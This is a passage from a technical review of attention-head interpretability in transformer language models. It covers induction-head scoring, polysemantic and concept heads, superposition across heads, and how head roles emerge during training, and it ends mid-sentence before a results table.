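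To measure prefix matching, the researchers generate 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeat them until the sequence has occurred four times. They put a start token in front. If $R$ contains the positions after the first pass and $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, the score is

$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\;\sum_{\substack{j < i \\ t_{j-1} = t_i}} a_{ij}$$

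The inner sum adds up the attention to every earlier token that followed a copy of the current one. The recipe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* could also mean a plain average of these attention weights, but with four passes that average could not exceed 0.5, and the paper reports scores of up to 0.94.

A shorter example is "fox bell rust fox bell rust", where only the last three tokens have an earlier copy. Suppose a head has these weights:

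| From | To the token that should come next | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Second "fox" | First "bell" | 0.9 |
| Second "bell" | First "rust" | 0.7 |
| Second "rust" | Second "fox" | 0.2 |

Its prefix-matching score is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.6.

To test copying, the researchers use 25 random tokens without repeats. They convert the head's output into logits, subtract the average logit and set negative values to zero, so that only increases count. They then compare the increase for the attended token with the increases for all tokens in the sequence. A score of 1 means the head raises only the attended token's logit, and −1 means it raises only the logits of other tokens. If a head attending to "fox" raises "fox" by 3 and "bell" and "rust" by 0.5 each, "fox" gets 75% of the increase, which is 0.5 on a linear scale from −1 to 1.

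The scores are averages over only ten sequences, and small details of the test can change them. The researchers forgot to include the start token in the copying test, and they warn that without one, some heads that match prefixes in real text get unusually low scores. This is plausible, since induction heads often attend to the start token when there is no match.

In small models without feed-forward networks, both scores correlate well with the eigenvalue measures, so a high score there is good evidence of the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues say they cannot yet fully reverse engineer the more complex induction heads in large models.

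### Why a high score leaves the role open

Because both definitions use the same name, people easily credit findings about one to the other. People often describe induction heads as a two-head circuit and then add that they may account for most in-context learning, the use of earlier tokens to better predict later ones. The circuit comes from toy models, while the claim about large models concerns heads chosen by their scores. Elhage and colleagues did connect the two, though, writing that large models also have many induction heads built on a previous-token head, and that this appears to be central to in-context learning in models of all sizes. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that circuits with the same or a similar mechanism, which can match similar as well as identical tokens, perform most in-context learning in large models. They rated the evidence that induction heads are the main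 source of in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without feed-forward networks, but as medium and correlational for large models, where they ran no ablations.

Another problem is that random tokens remove almost everything a head could use in ordinary text, such as grammar, topic and word meaning. Without those signals, a head that normally does something complicated with them may only continue the repeated sequence. Its high score would then reflect a fallback behavior, and two heads with different roles in ordinary text could look identical.

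In GPT-2 small, the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 all rank in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying, so all four are reasonable candidates for induction heads under the behavioral definition. But of these, only the name movers act directly on the answer in the IOI circuit, which is the kind of effect the copying score measures.

The test can also miss heads that depend heavily on context. In an experiment on GPT-2 small, researchers replaced the distant part of the text that a head receives with unrelated text and measured how much the model's loss increased. Some heads were very sensitive to this change but had low induction scores. These heads may follow repeated patterns only in natural text, or they may use the context for something else, and the experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

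One reply is that the scores were meant as a scale rather than a pass-fail test. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* supports this reading by describing the measurements as a continuum in which a clear subset of heads scores far above chance. A high score would then be a reason to examine a head more closely. This reading answers the complaint that heads don't divide neatly into induction heads and others, but not the worry about fallback behavior, because a score of 0.94 on random tokens is still weak evidence of what the head does with a news article.

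### Heads with the same score and different attention

Even on repeated text, the prefix-matching score doesn't show how a head divides its attention among earlier matches. When a token has occurred several times, the score adds up the attention to all the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. The fourth time a sequence appears, there are three such tokens, and the contribution is 0.9 whether a head puts 0.9 on the latest, 0.9 on the first, or 0.3 on each.

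Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, compared five heads with similar attention patterns in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition and head 6 to the first. Head 4 spread its attention about equally over all the repetitions, and head 7 also attended to the tokens around each successor.

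They then scrambled the words of the third repetition, and heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. The minimal mechanism would still attend to it, because the key of a token's successor in the scrambled copy still records that token. The minimal mechanism also gives equal weight to all successors of the same token, which rules it out for heads 1 and 6. So at least these four heads use more information than the previous token alone.

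Matching on several earlier tokens could explain why heads ignore a scrambled copy, but it may not explain all of the results. In another test, Saanum and Schulz mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, each occurring three times. Most of the heads preferred successors from the matching version. Head 7 spread its attention over all versions during the first three phrases and only later favored the matching one. Saanum and Schulz suggest that it adapts to the text, perhaps with the help of an error signal. Their evidence is attention patterns from one model and one phrase, without ablations, so it is stronger evidence that these heads differ than it is for any particular account of how they adapt.

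### Translation heads and concept heads

Some heads that continue random sequences can also follow a pattern when the words themselves change. Olsson and colleagues looked for such heads in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and described three examples:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

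When the same text appears in English, French and German, the translation head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the next word. Its attention skips back and forth where the languages order words differently. It does not always raise the logit of the right translation. The researchers guess that later layers have to process its output first, which would fit its low copying score.

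A pattern-matching head was tested on lines such as "January bird", each followed by a number that depended on the categories of its two words. To predict the number for "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which repeats a word but pairs a color with an animal. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to correct positions.

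Olsson and colleagues propose that these heads complete sequences by similarity, and that literal copying is the special case in which the earlier text is identical. They also suggest that the heads may copy literally when they read the original tokens and follow meaning when they read what earlier layers have computed. Either explanation supports the concern about random tokens, since literal copying would be only part of what the head does. However, the three heads are hand-picked examples, and the search was limited to heads with high induction scores, so it could not have found a head that translates but does not continue random sequences.

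Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, searched separately for both kinds of copying in four language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7b. In their example, the model splits the word "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head copies these pieces one at a time, while a concept induction head copies the whole word.

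To find concept heads, they put a word of several tokens after a random sequence and repeated the sequence up to the word's first token. They also made a corrupted prompt in which random tokens replaced the first copy, so the model could not know which word to expect. They then patched one head's output from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, at the position just before the word starts again. With $c_2$ for the word's second token and $C$ for the set of 1,024 test words and names, the score is

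$$\text{concept copying} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\right]$$

The next token at that position is "w", so a head that already raises the probability of "ax" may be copying the whole word. For token copying, the researchers used random tokens instead of a word and measured the effect on the next token. As a control, they checked whether any head also raised the probability of the second of two random tokens. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words, which suggests that concept heads copy meaningful units rather than any run of tokens.

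The two scores were not correlated, and few heads scored near the top on both. Token heads mostly attended to the next token, as prefix matching requires, and concept heads to the last token of the next word. Some heads show both patterns. In Llama-2-7b, head 11.2 ranks third for token copying but also attends to the ends of words, while head 13.23 is a concept head that gives some attention to the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word.

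Ablation gives the best reason to separate concept heads from token heads. In the experiments, models continued lists of words by repeating them or by giving translations, synonyms or antonyms. Removing the top concept heads from Llama-2-7b reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on literal copying. Removing the top token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but had little effect on the tasks that depend on meaning. Neither removal affected copying of ordinary English words, which the model can do with either type of head. The effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

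After researchers removed 32 of its token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. For example, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out a phrase. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form with the same meaning.

A test on random tokens would miss most concept heads, because these heads attend to the ends of words and random tokens don't form words. A head can therefore be important for copying from context but score too low to meet the behavioral definition of an induction head.

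### Semantic induction heads

Concept heads still continue something that occurred earlier. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) extended the term "induction head" further, to heads that link related words. If a text mentions a pen and writing, such a head attends to "pen" and raises the logit of "writing", because a pen is used for writing.

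They searched InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, using 1,000 samples from a dataset of scientific abstracts with labeled relations. For a related pair of words, they considered a head only when it gave its largest attention weight to the first word and that weight was more than 2.2 times the next largest. They converted the head's output into a probability $p_k$ for each token $k$ that had already occurred, subtracted the average $\bar{p}$ and dropped negative values. The relation index is the second word's share of what remains:

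$$\text{relation index} = \frac{\max(0,\, p_{\text{second}} - \bar{p})}{\sum_k \max(0,\, p_k - \bar{p})}$$

For subjects and objects, the best heads had average indexes close to 0.3, compared with less than 0.1 when Ren and colleagues replaced the second word with an arbitrary one. They also tested seven semantic relations, such as "part of" and "used for", and found 5 to 15 heads for each. The same heads often served several relations, and they conclude that the mapping between relations and heads is many-to-many.

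These heads don't meet either half of the behavioral definition. The current token need not have appeared earlier, so there is no prefix to match, and the head raises the logit of a different token from the one it attends to. The test also doesn't check for an earlier head that shifts information by one position. The results are evidence that some heads link related words, but "relation head" would be a better name, because "induction" suggests a connection to in-context copying that the index does not measure.

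### What each definition is good for

The mechanistic definition lets researchers derive how a head will behave on text they have not tested, and study how training produces it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a simplified task and a modified transformer to explain the weight structure of induction heads in two-layer models. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found in experiments that only three of those dimensions account for how an induction head emerges. The time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the input length. Such results require a definition that specifies how the weights are arranged, which a score on random tokens does not do. However, researchers can rarely confirm that arrangement in a large model.

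The behavioral definition can be applied to any model whose activations are available. Tom Lieberum, in another comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, used it to find candidates in public models, such as head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL. The definition is useful for choosing heads to study more closely and for comparing models, provided researchers report the scores and the kind of text they used. Further tests are needed to show that such a head drives translation or relies on a previous-token head.

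Other head types also have behavioral and mechanistic definitions, though researchers discuss them less. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measures previous-token heads by their average attention to the preceding position in ordinary text. This behavioral score does not measure what the head writes. A head could score perfectly without writing anything that an induction head can use as a key, and it would then not be a previous-token head in the mechanistic sense. The score is weaker in this respect than the definition of induction heads, which includes copying.

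Behaviorally, a duplicate-token head is defined as one that attends to earlier copies of the current token. In the IOI circuit, such heads signal that a name is a repeat. In the alternative mechanism for GPT-2, a head with the same attention pattern supplies the position that an induction head uses to find the next token. The attention pattern alone would not show whether a head contributes to the first computation, the second, or both.

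## Inspecting every head and splitting heads into parts

Scoring heads for one behavior, or tracing one task, leaves most of a model's heads unexamined. The IOI circuit, for example, leaves out 118 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 and estimated that about 90% of them perform at least two tasks. If that is right, a taxonomy with one class per head would misdescribe most of the heads.

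### Crediting features to heads

Kissane and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small. At each position, the autoencoder receives the outputs of all 12 heads, taken just before the matrix $W_O$ and joined into one vector of 768 numbers, 64 from each head. Usually about 20 or fewer features are active at a time. In a smaller two-layer model, one feature is active when "board" should come next because it followed the current token earlier in the text, as when "black" appears again after "blackboard".

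The direction $d_i$ of feature $i$ also has 64 numbers for each head. To find out how much of the feature comes from head $k$, the researchers took the length of that head's slice and divided it by the total length of all the slices:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If a layer had three heads with slices of length 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the first head would get 60% of the credit and the others 20% each. For each head, the researchers ranked the features by this share and kept the top ten. They then studied the texts that activate each feature, the earlier tokens it draws on and the words it makes more likely.

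The share depends only on the autoencoder's weights, so it ignores how often a feature is active. This helps reveal rare roles, but a head's top ten may include features that rarely matter. The ranking also lists ten features for every head, even if other heads contribute more to some of them.

### What the 144 heads seemed to do

In layers 0 to 3, most features concerned single tokens or pairs of adjacent tokens. Features in layers 4 to 9 were more abstract, such as groups of related verbs or phrases about reasoning. Features in the last layer mostly went back to making grammatical adjustments and completing word pairs. The researchers recognized several known head types, including induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads, and added new ones such as "preposition mover" heads.

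For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Kissane and colleagues called these heads candidates for a single role, and based the 90% estimate on the other 130. In another count, they judged that 9% of heads plausibly had a single role and another 5% mostly did.

They checked one of the 130 heads without using autoencoders. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and that it predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. The researchers built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 raised the model's loss the most on both tasks. This shows that the head matters for two quite different tasks, but it doesn't show what the head contributes to each. In the IOI circuit the same head is a backup name mover, which might be another case of the copying it does with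 digits.

The features also differed between two induction heads in layer 5. Those of head 5.1 mostly responded when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text, while those of 5.5 needed only one. On random repeated tokens, 5.1's induction score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the match grew longer, whereas 5.5 already scored about 0.7 on short matches. When the researchers replaced the first token of a two-token match in real text, 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43. Only the name repeats in IOI prompts, which may be why 5.5 belongs to the IOI circuit and 5.1 does not.

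### What the 90% estimate depends on

A single researcher inspected all 144 heads, so nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed. The test for a single role was also strict, since all ten of a head's features had to be closely related. In random samples from the autoencoders for GPT-2 small, people could interpret 80% of the features on average. If each of a single-role head's ten features independently had an 80% chance of being interpretable, all ten would be interpretable only 11% of the time. A head's top features may be clearer than average, and the researcher may have excused an odd one, but some single-role heads could well have failed the test because not all of their features were interpretable.

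Conversely, a head with one dominant role and one minor role could appear to have only one, because its top ten features might all come from the dominant role. Kissane and colleagues therefore say their method cannot prove that a head has a single role. They also acknowledge they may have missed some single-role heads because a pattern was not evident from ten features.

The hardest problem is deciding when two features belong to the same role. The researchers found hundreds of induction features, each for a different next token. Anyone who knows about induction heads would group them as one role, but a reader without that concept might see hundreds of unrelated words. The number of roles a reader counts therefore depends on which general concepts they already know.

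Earlier work had identified an "answer selection head" in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models, that finds the correct option in a multiple-choice question. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that, in ordinary text, none of the examples that activated this head most were multiple-choice questions. The head also worked on sentiment labels and on dialogues between two speakers, among other things. Someone who read one feature for each of these three uses could easily have counted three roles.

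Luger and colleagues instead suspect that there is one. In all the examples they analyzed, the OV circuit copies content from the attended token. The QK circuit matches content the model has marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to produce such content. They also passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. These features represented other kinds of relevant content, although they pointed in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream. The head therefore treats them alike even though the rest of the model represents them separately.

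This is good evidence that at least some of the head's behaviors share a mechanism. But the researchers examined only a handful of examples and say they lack a description precise enough to test on every input. Almost any set of behaviors fits a description as vague as "copies relevant content". A broad description identifies a single role only if it predicts what the head will do on new text, as copy suppression did for head 10.7.

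The 90% figure is therefore best read as the share of heads whose top features one reader could not group under a single theme. It is a strong reason to expect that a typical head in GPT-2 small has several roles, but describing the features at a different level of detail could change the number considerably.

### Heads with clearly separate behaviors

The evidence of separate roles is stronger for two heads, because researchers classified their behavior on a large amount of text or measured its effect on predictions. The first is head 1.4 in a four-layer model that has attention but no feed-forward networks. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* traced how this model predicts repeated argument names in Python function documentation. Head 1.4 acted as an induction head in one part of the prompt and as a rough previous-token head in another.

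To see what else the head does, researchers ran the model on 5,000 prompts of web text and code from its training data. This produced about 5 million rows of attention weights, one for each attending position. They assigned a row to a behavior if that behavior accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. The most common behavior was attention to a few preceding tokens, followed by attention to the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Many rows fit none of the definitions.

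They then wrote prompts for three behaviors and forced the head to attend only to the start token at the position where the behavior occurs. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was right, and the average probability of the right token, before and after this change.

| Behavior of head 1.4 | Prompts | Right, normal | Right, changed | Probability, normal | Probability, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
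| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Attending from an indented new line to a more deeply indented one | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attending to the preceding tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Forcing the head to attend to the start token at other positions made little difference. The model therefore depends on the head for all three behaviors, at least on prompts designed to bring them out. The researchers did not determine how one set of weights produces the three patterns, so some of the patterns could share a mechanism.

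The second head is in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers already knew that it attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps to compute the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also attends between the two tokens of years from 1000 to 1999, which the model splits into, for example, "1" and "776". The head attends from the second token to the first. They also found that it connects the parts of long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret".

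When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most, the three behaviors formed separate clusters for years, words and line breaks. They treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because a difference in the plot might not affect the attention scores. A broad label could cover both years and words, since a year in two tokens is also a kind of split word. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* called this kind of head a "subword joining head". Even a narrow label such as "year head" would have been slightly wrong, because the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, which was not apparent from the attention patterns or the features.

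Successor heads, which Gould and colleagues described in 2023, continue an ordered series. Kissane and colleagues found a feature for this in GPT-2 small that is active on "suspects, aged 16 to" and makes "17" more likely. They also cite the work on successor heads as evidence that heads often perform different functions on different inputs. "Successor head" therefore describes one thing such a head does, and the head may need other labels too.

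### Inactive heads and heads without a type

Head 1.4 seems to use the start token as many heads in BERT use SEP, attending to it when none of the head's behaviors applies. A head is called dormant if it stays in this state on most texts and becomes active only on particular inputs.

Whether a head looks dormant depends on the text it processes. Head 1.4 couldn't compare the indentation of lines of code in a collection of novels, and a head with only that role might attend to the start token throughout. "Dormant" therefore describes a head on a given kind of text and shouldn't be a class in a taxonomy of roles. Methods that search for the inputs on which a head is most active, or that rank features by weight, are more likely to find rare roles than averaging over ordinary text is. They can also make a rare role look more important than it is.

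Other heads are active but hard to classify. For some tokens that combine a line break with indentation, about 87% of head 1.4's attention rows fit none of the defined behaviors. The researchers saw many consistent patterns among these rows that they had not defined in advance, such as the attention to deeper indentation. A large "unknown" share may therefore result from defining too few behaviors.

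In another case, Luger and colleagues found a precise rule that explained only part of what a head in a middle layer does. They wrote 185 sentences that each name five cities and claim that all are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. This is because a country and its own cities point in similar directions in the residual stream (average cosine similarity 0.17), but the head's weights turn them into queries and keys that point in opposing directions (−0.47). For cities in other countries, the similarity is close to zero.

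On ordinary text, the rule was much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. Other examples did not involve places, or contained only places from one region. A name such as "same-set suppression head" would suggest that the researchers understand the head more fully than they do.

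*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) points out that a head that seems uninterpretable may have several roles, or may perform only part of a function that several heads share. These cases are hard to tell apart by examining heads one at a time.

### One function spread over several heads

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic raised the possibility of "attention head superposition", in which the units that a model computes with do not correspond to its individual heads. *Gated Attention Blocks*, a report on an attempt to remove this effect, distinguishes it from polysemantic heads. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must overlap.

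A small example shows how two heads can compute something that neither can compute alone. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, discuss the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. They credit the case of two bits to Viswanathan. Suppose a head gives every 0 a weight $\alpha_0$ and a value $v_0$, and every 1 a weight $\alpha_1$ and a value $v_1$. Its output is $v_0$ for two zeros, $v_1$ for two ones, and for one of each

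$$\frac{\alpha_0 v_0 + \alpha_1 v_1}{\alpha_0 + \alpha_1}$$

This always lies on the line between $v_0$ and $v_1$, so a linear readout, which can make only one cut, cannot separate the mixed inputs from both of the others. Two heads can solve the problem. In this made-up example, head A gives ones three times the weight of zeros and has the values 0 and 1. Head B gives zeros three times the weight of ones and has the values 0 and −1.

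| Input | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One zero, one one | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Two ones | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A later component can compute XOR correctly every time by checking whether the sum is above 0.25. Inspecting the heads separately would suggest labels such as "attends to ones" and "attends to zeros". Both labels are correct, but neither describes XOR, which exists only in the sum.

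*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argues that a task pushes a model to spread functions over heads when the right output depends on a combination of several earlier tokens. Apart from its weight, what a head copies from a token depends only on that token, so heads that attend to different tokens have to produce the right output together, through outputs that add up or cancel. The evidence is a one-layer model trained on an artificial problem, which shows how such sharing can arise but not how common it is in language models.

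Kissane and colleagues allowed for this possibility by training their autoencoders on whole layers instead of single heads. This helped when they returned to the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had shown that the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a position, but had not worked out how the model represents it. The features of layers 5 and 6, which contain the circuit's induction heads, suggested that the model encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and" in "Mary and John".

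To test this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output of both layers at the second "John" with the output from prompts that had different names and extra text, which changed the names' absolute positions and the distance between them. As long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against removing the output entirely. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", the model kept 43%. The signal therefore depends heavily on the word "and", which is not clear from the names of the heads involved.

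In 2025, researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, went further and gave every feature its own attention pattern. Their "multitoken transcoder" is a separate network trained to predict the output of a layer from its input. It computes features at each source position, then moves each feature $f$ between positions with a weighted combination of the patterns $A^{(k)}$ of the model's heads:

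$$A_f = c_{f,0}\, I + \sum_k c_{f,k}\, A^{(k)}$$

The identity matrix $I$ lets information stay where it is. The weights $c_{f,k}$ show which heads the feature uses. If one weight is much larger than the others, the feature relies mainly on one head, and a conventional label may be enough. If several are large, the feature belongs to a group of heads. One head can also appear in the combinations of many features, so the method can describe both polysemantic heads and functions shared across heads. But the transcoder only imitates the layer, and it may combine heads in ways the model does not.

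### Singular vectors within a head

Another approach keeps the head but divides its weights into smaller parts. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, object that the field has built an "ever-growing but discrete dictionary" of named heads. They use singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts. For the QK circuit, this gives

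$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_{r=1}^{d_h} \lambda_r\, (x_i \cdot q_r)(x_j \cdot k_r)$$

Each part has a query direction $q_r$, a key direction $k_r$ and a strength $\lambda_r$, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. The toy pronoun head has one part, in which $q_1$ is the pronoun coordinate, $k_1$ is the noun coordinate and $\lambda_1$ is 3. A wider head can have up to $d_h$ parts, and each may match different kinds of token. The OV circuit splits in the same way into directions the head reads and directions it writes.

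A part raises the attention score if the two dot products are both positive or both negative. It can therefore contain two matching rules, one for each case, and researchers have to interpret both.

Cho and colleagues had a language model describe the directions of the three strongest parts of each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B. They scored each description by how well it predicted which texts would activate the direction. Random predictions would get an F1 score of 0.143.

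In head 25 of layer 11, the second part of the QK circuit connects words about festivals with months, holidays and seasonal events. The two descriptions scored 0.96 and 1.00. When "pumpkin" comes after "Halloween", the head attends to "Halloween" and adds holiday-related information to "pumpkin". Setting $\lambda_2$ to zero weakened this attention.

The descriptions of the same head's first part concern geographical places, although Cho and colleagues call that part "position localization". The query side responds to phrases such as "from" followed by a place name, and the key side to strings such as "Inc", "NY" and "TX". The scores are lower, at 0.85 and 0.67. A researcher who had found the holiday behavior first might have named the whole head after it.

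High scores alone are weak evidence. Cho and colleagues point out that automatic methods can also produce plausible descriptions for random directions. They rely on the ablation to show that the parts matter, and report that many other directions scored zero.

The decomposition requires the query directions of different parts to be at right angles to one another, and the same holds for the key directions. A head's roles need not be arranged this way, and if two roles use overlapping directions, the decomposition will mix them. Cho and colleagues accept that a singular vector may have several meanings and that one meaning may span several vectors. The parts are useful places to look for roles, but they may need the same scrutiny as the head itself.

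They also propose replacing named types with a continuous map, on which each head's coordinates come from its first query and key directions. Heads that are closer on this map tend to have more similar attention patterns, but the correlation is weak. One reason may be that the map uses only the first part of each head. For example, it would position head 25 by its attention to places and leave out its attention to holidays.

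### When heads have to share tasks

Theoretical work can help explain when to expect a head to have several roles. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, studies how many links between tokens the queries and keys of one layer can store. In the simplest case, each of $m$ items must attend to exactly one other item, chosen arbitrarily. The items' vectors have $d$ coordinates. If $m$ is much larger than $d$, the vectors overlap and the links interfere with one another.

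Adler's construction divides the links among $m/d$ heads, so that each head has $d$ links to store and less interference to cope with. The total width of all the keys then has to grow as

$$\text{one head: } \left(\frac{m}{d}\right)^2 \log m, \qquad \frac{m}{d} \text{ heads: } \frac{m}{d} \log m$$

With 512 items and 64 coordinates, a single head needs about eight times the total width of eight smaller heads, ignoring constants. The single-head result applies only to this kind of construction, and a better design might need less width. In experiments with trained layers, though, the minimum width closely followed the formula for several heads, and single heads often failed where several small ones succeeded. Multiple heads kept their advantage in a full transformer layer with word vectors from GPT-2.

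In this construction every head stores many unrelated links, 64 in the example, so no head has a common theme even though the heads divide the work efficiently. Real language is more regular than these arbitrary links, and a single role, such as attending from pronouns to nouns, covers many pairs of words. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect unrelated links in one head, but it cannot predict how many roles a person would count.

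Hsu and Xu consider limits on what a head can write. Their example is a list of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $M$, from which the model must be able to read both the smallest and the largest with a linear classifier. One head can easily support either task. Finding the minimum is simplest if small numbers get more weight, and finding the maximum if large numbers do, so a head that has to support both faces a conflict. If its values have $d$ coordinates, $p$ binary digits after the point and a length of at most $\ell$, then

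$$d\,(1 + p + \log_2 \ell) \;\geq\; \min\left\{\left\lfloor 1 + \sqrt{M-1} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{2} \right\rfloor\right\}$$

With two heads, the number of coordinates only has to grow with the logarithm of $M$. The theorem guarantees a large gap only for very long lists. For 2,001 numbers between 1 and 1,000,001, the left side must be at least 1,000 for a single head, while the two heads in Hsu and Xu's construction use about 976 together. For XOR on $n$ bits, they prove that the number of heads times the degree of the polynomial applied to their output must be at least $n$. Fewer heads are enough if later components do more of the computation, so the number of tasks alone does not determine how many heads a model needs.

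These results concern what heads can do, but training may not find the best arrangement. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer models to predict two quantities from examples in the input. Each quantity depended on four of six input variables, and two of the variables mattered for both. Solving one task well requires a pair of heads whose weights have opposite signs.

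With four heads, the model gave each task its own pair of heads. With three heads, the results varied between training runs, but in one case a single head served as the positive head for the first task and the negative head for the second, and the model still handled both tasks as if it had separate pairs. With two heads, it learned one compromise that favored the shared variables. The same two tasks can produce specialized heads in one model and a polysemantic head in another, depending only on how many heads the model has. A language model has far more regularities to learn than it has heads, so the three-head case is probably the better guide. However, a language model can also divide the work between layers, which a one-layer model cannot do.

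## How head roles form and change during training

Most studies of head types examine a model once, after training. A few research groups instead score the heads at several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. This lets them see when a role appears, whether the same heads keep it, and whether the model needs it to learn something else.

### Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning

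*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al.) analyzes checkpoints of 34 decoders and measures in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. This difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, on a geometric average.

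Induction heads formed in the same window of training in every model with more than one layer, and the change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models, which cannot build induction heads, never acquired much in-context learning. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, one model became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", a mistake an induction head would cause because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

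Two things that appear together may still have a common cause, so the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to build. They let each head $h$ mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it, in a proportion learned during training:

$$k_j^h \;\rightarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k_j^h + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\right) k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ lies between 0 and 1. With this change, a head no longer needs an earlier previous-token head to get information about the token before each position. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models should now show it and deeper models should show it sooner, and both happened. In small models without feed-forward networks, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning at every point from the start of the window to the end of training.

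The case is weaker for large models. The researchers ran no ablations on them, and they had only about 15 checkpoints for each, so a coincidence in timing would be less surprising. Other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers may form in the same window, and large models have more heads that could take part in them. The gap between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th stays at 0.4 nats after the window, but both losses keep falling, and other mechanisms may be responsible for the later improvement on the 500th. Olsson and colleagues are therefore more confident that their claim holds at the time of the jump than at the end of training.

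### Syntactic attention and grammar in BERT

BERT goes through a similar change when heads begin to link grammatically related words. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-base from three random starting points in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. At each checkpoint, they used Clark and colleagues' method to score how well the best heads for each relation linked words to their grammatical parents. They also tested the model on BLiMP, which measures how often a model scores the acceptable sentence in a pair above the unacceptable one.

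Chen and colleagues found that syntactic attention appeared almost entirely within a brief window, during a steep drop in loss. It then leveled off, while the loss kept falling and accuracy on BLiMP began to rise sharply. This order suggests that the heads help the model acquire grammar. But among models trained from different random starting points, those with better syntactic attention did not perform better.

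To test for a causal link, they added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The set $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative one promotes it. The results after 100,000 training steps were:

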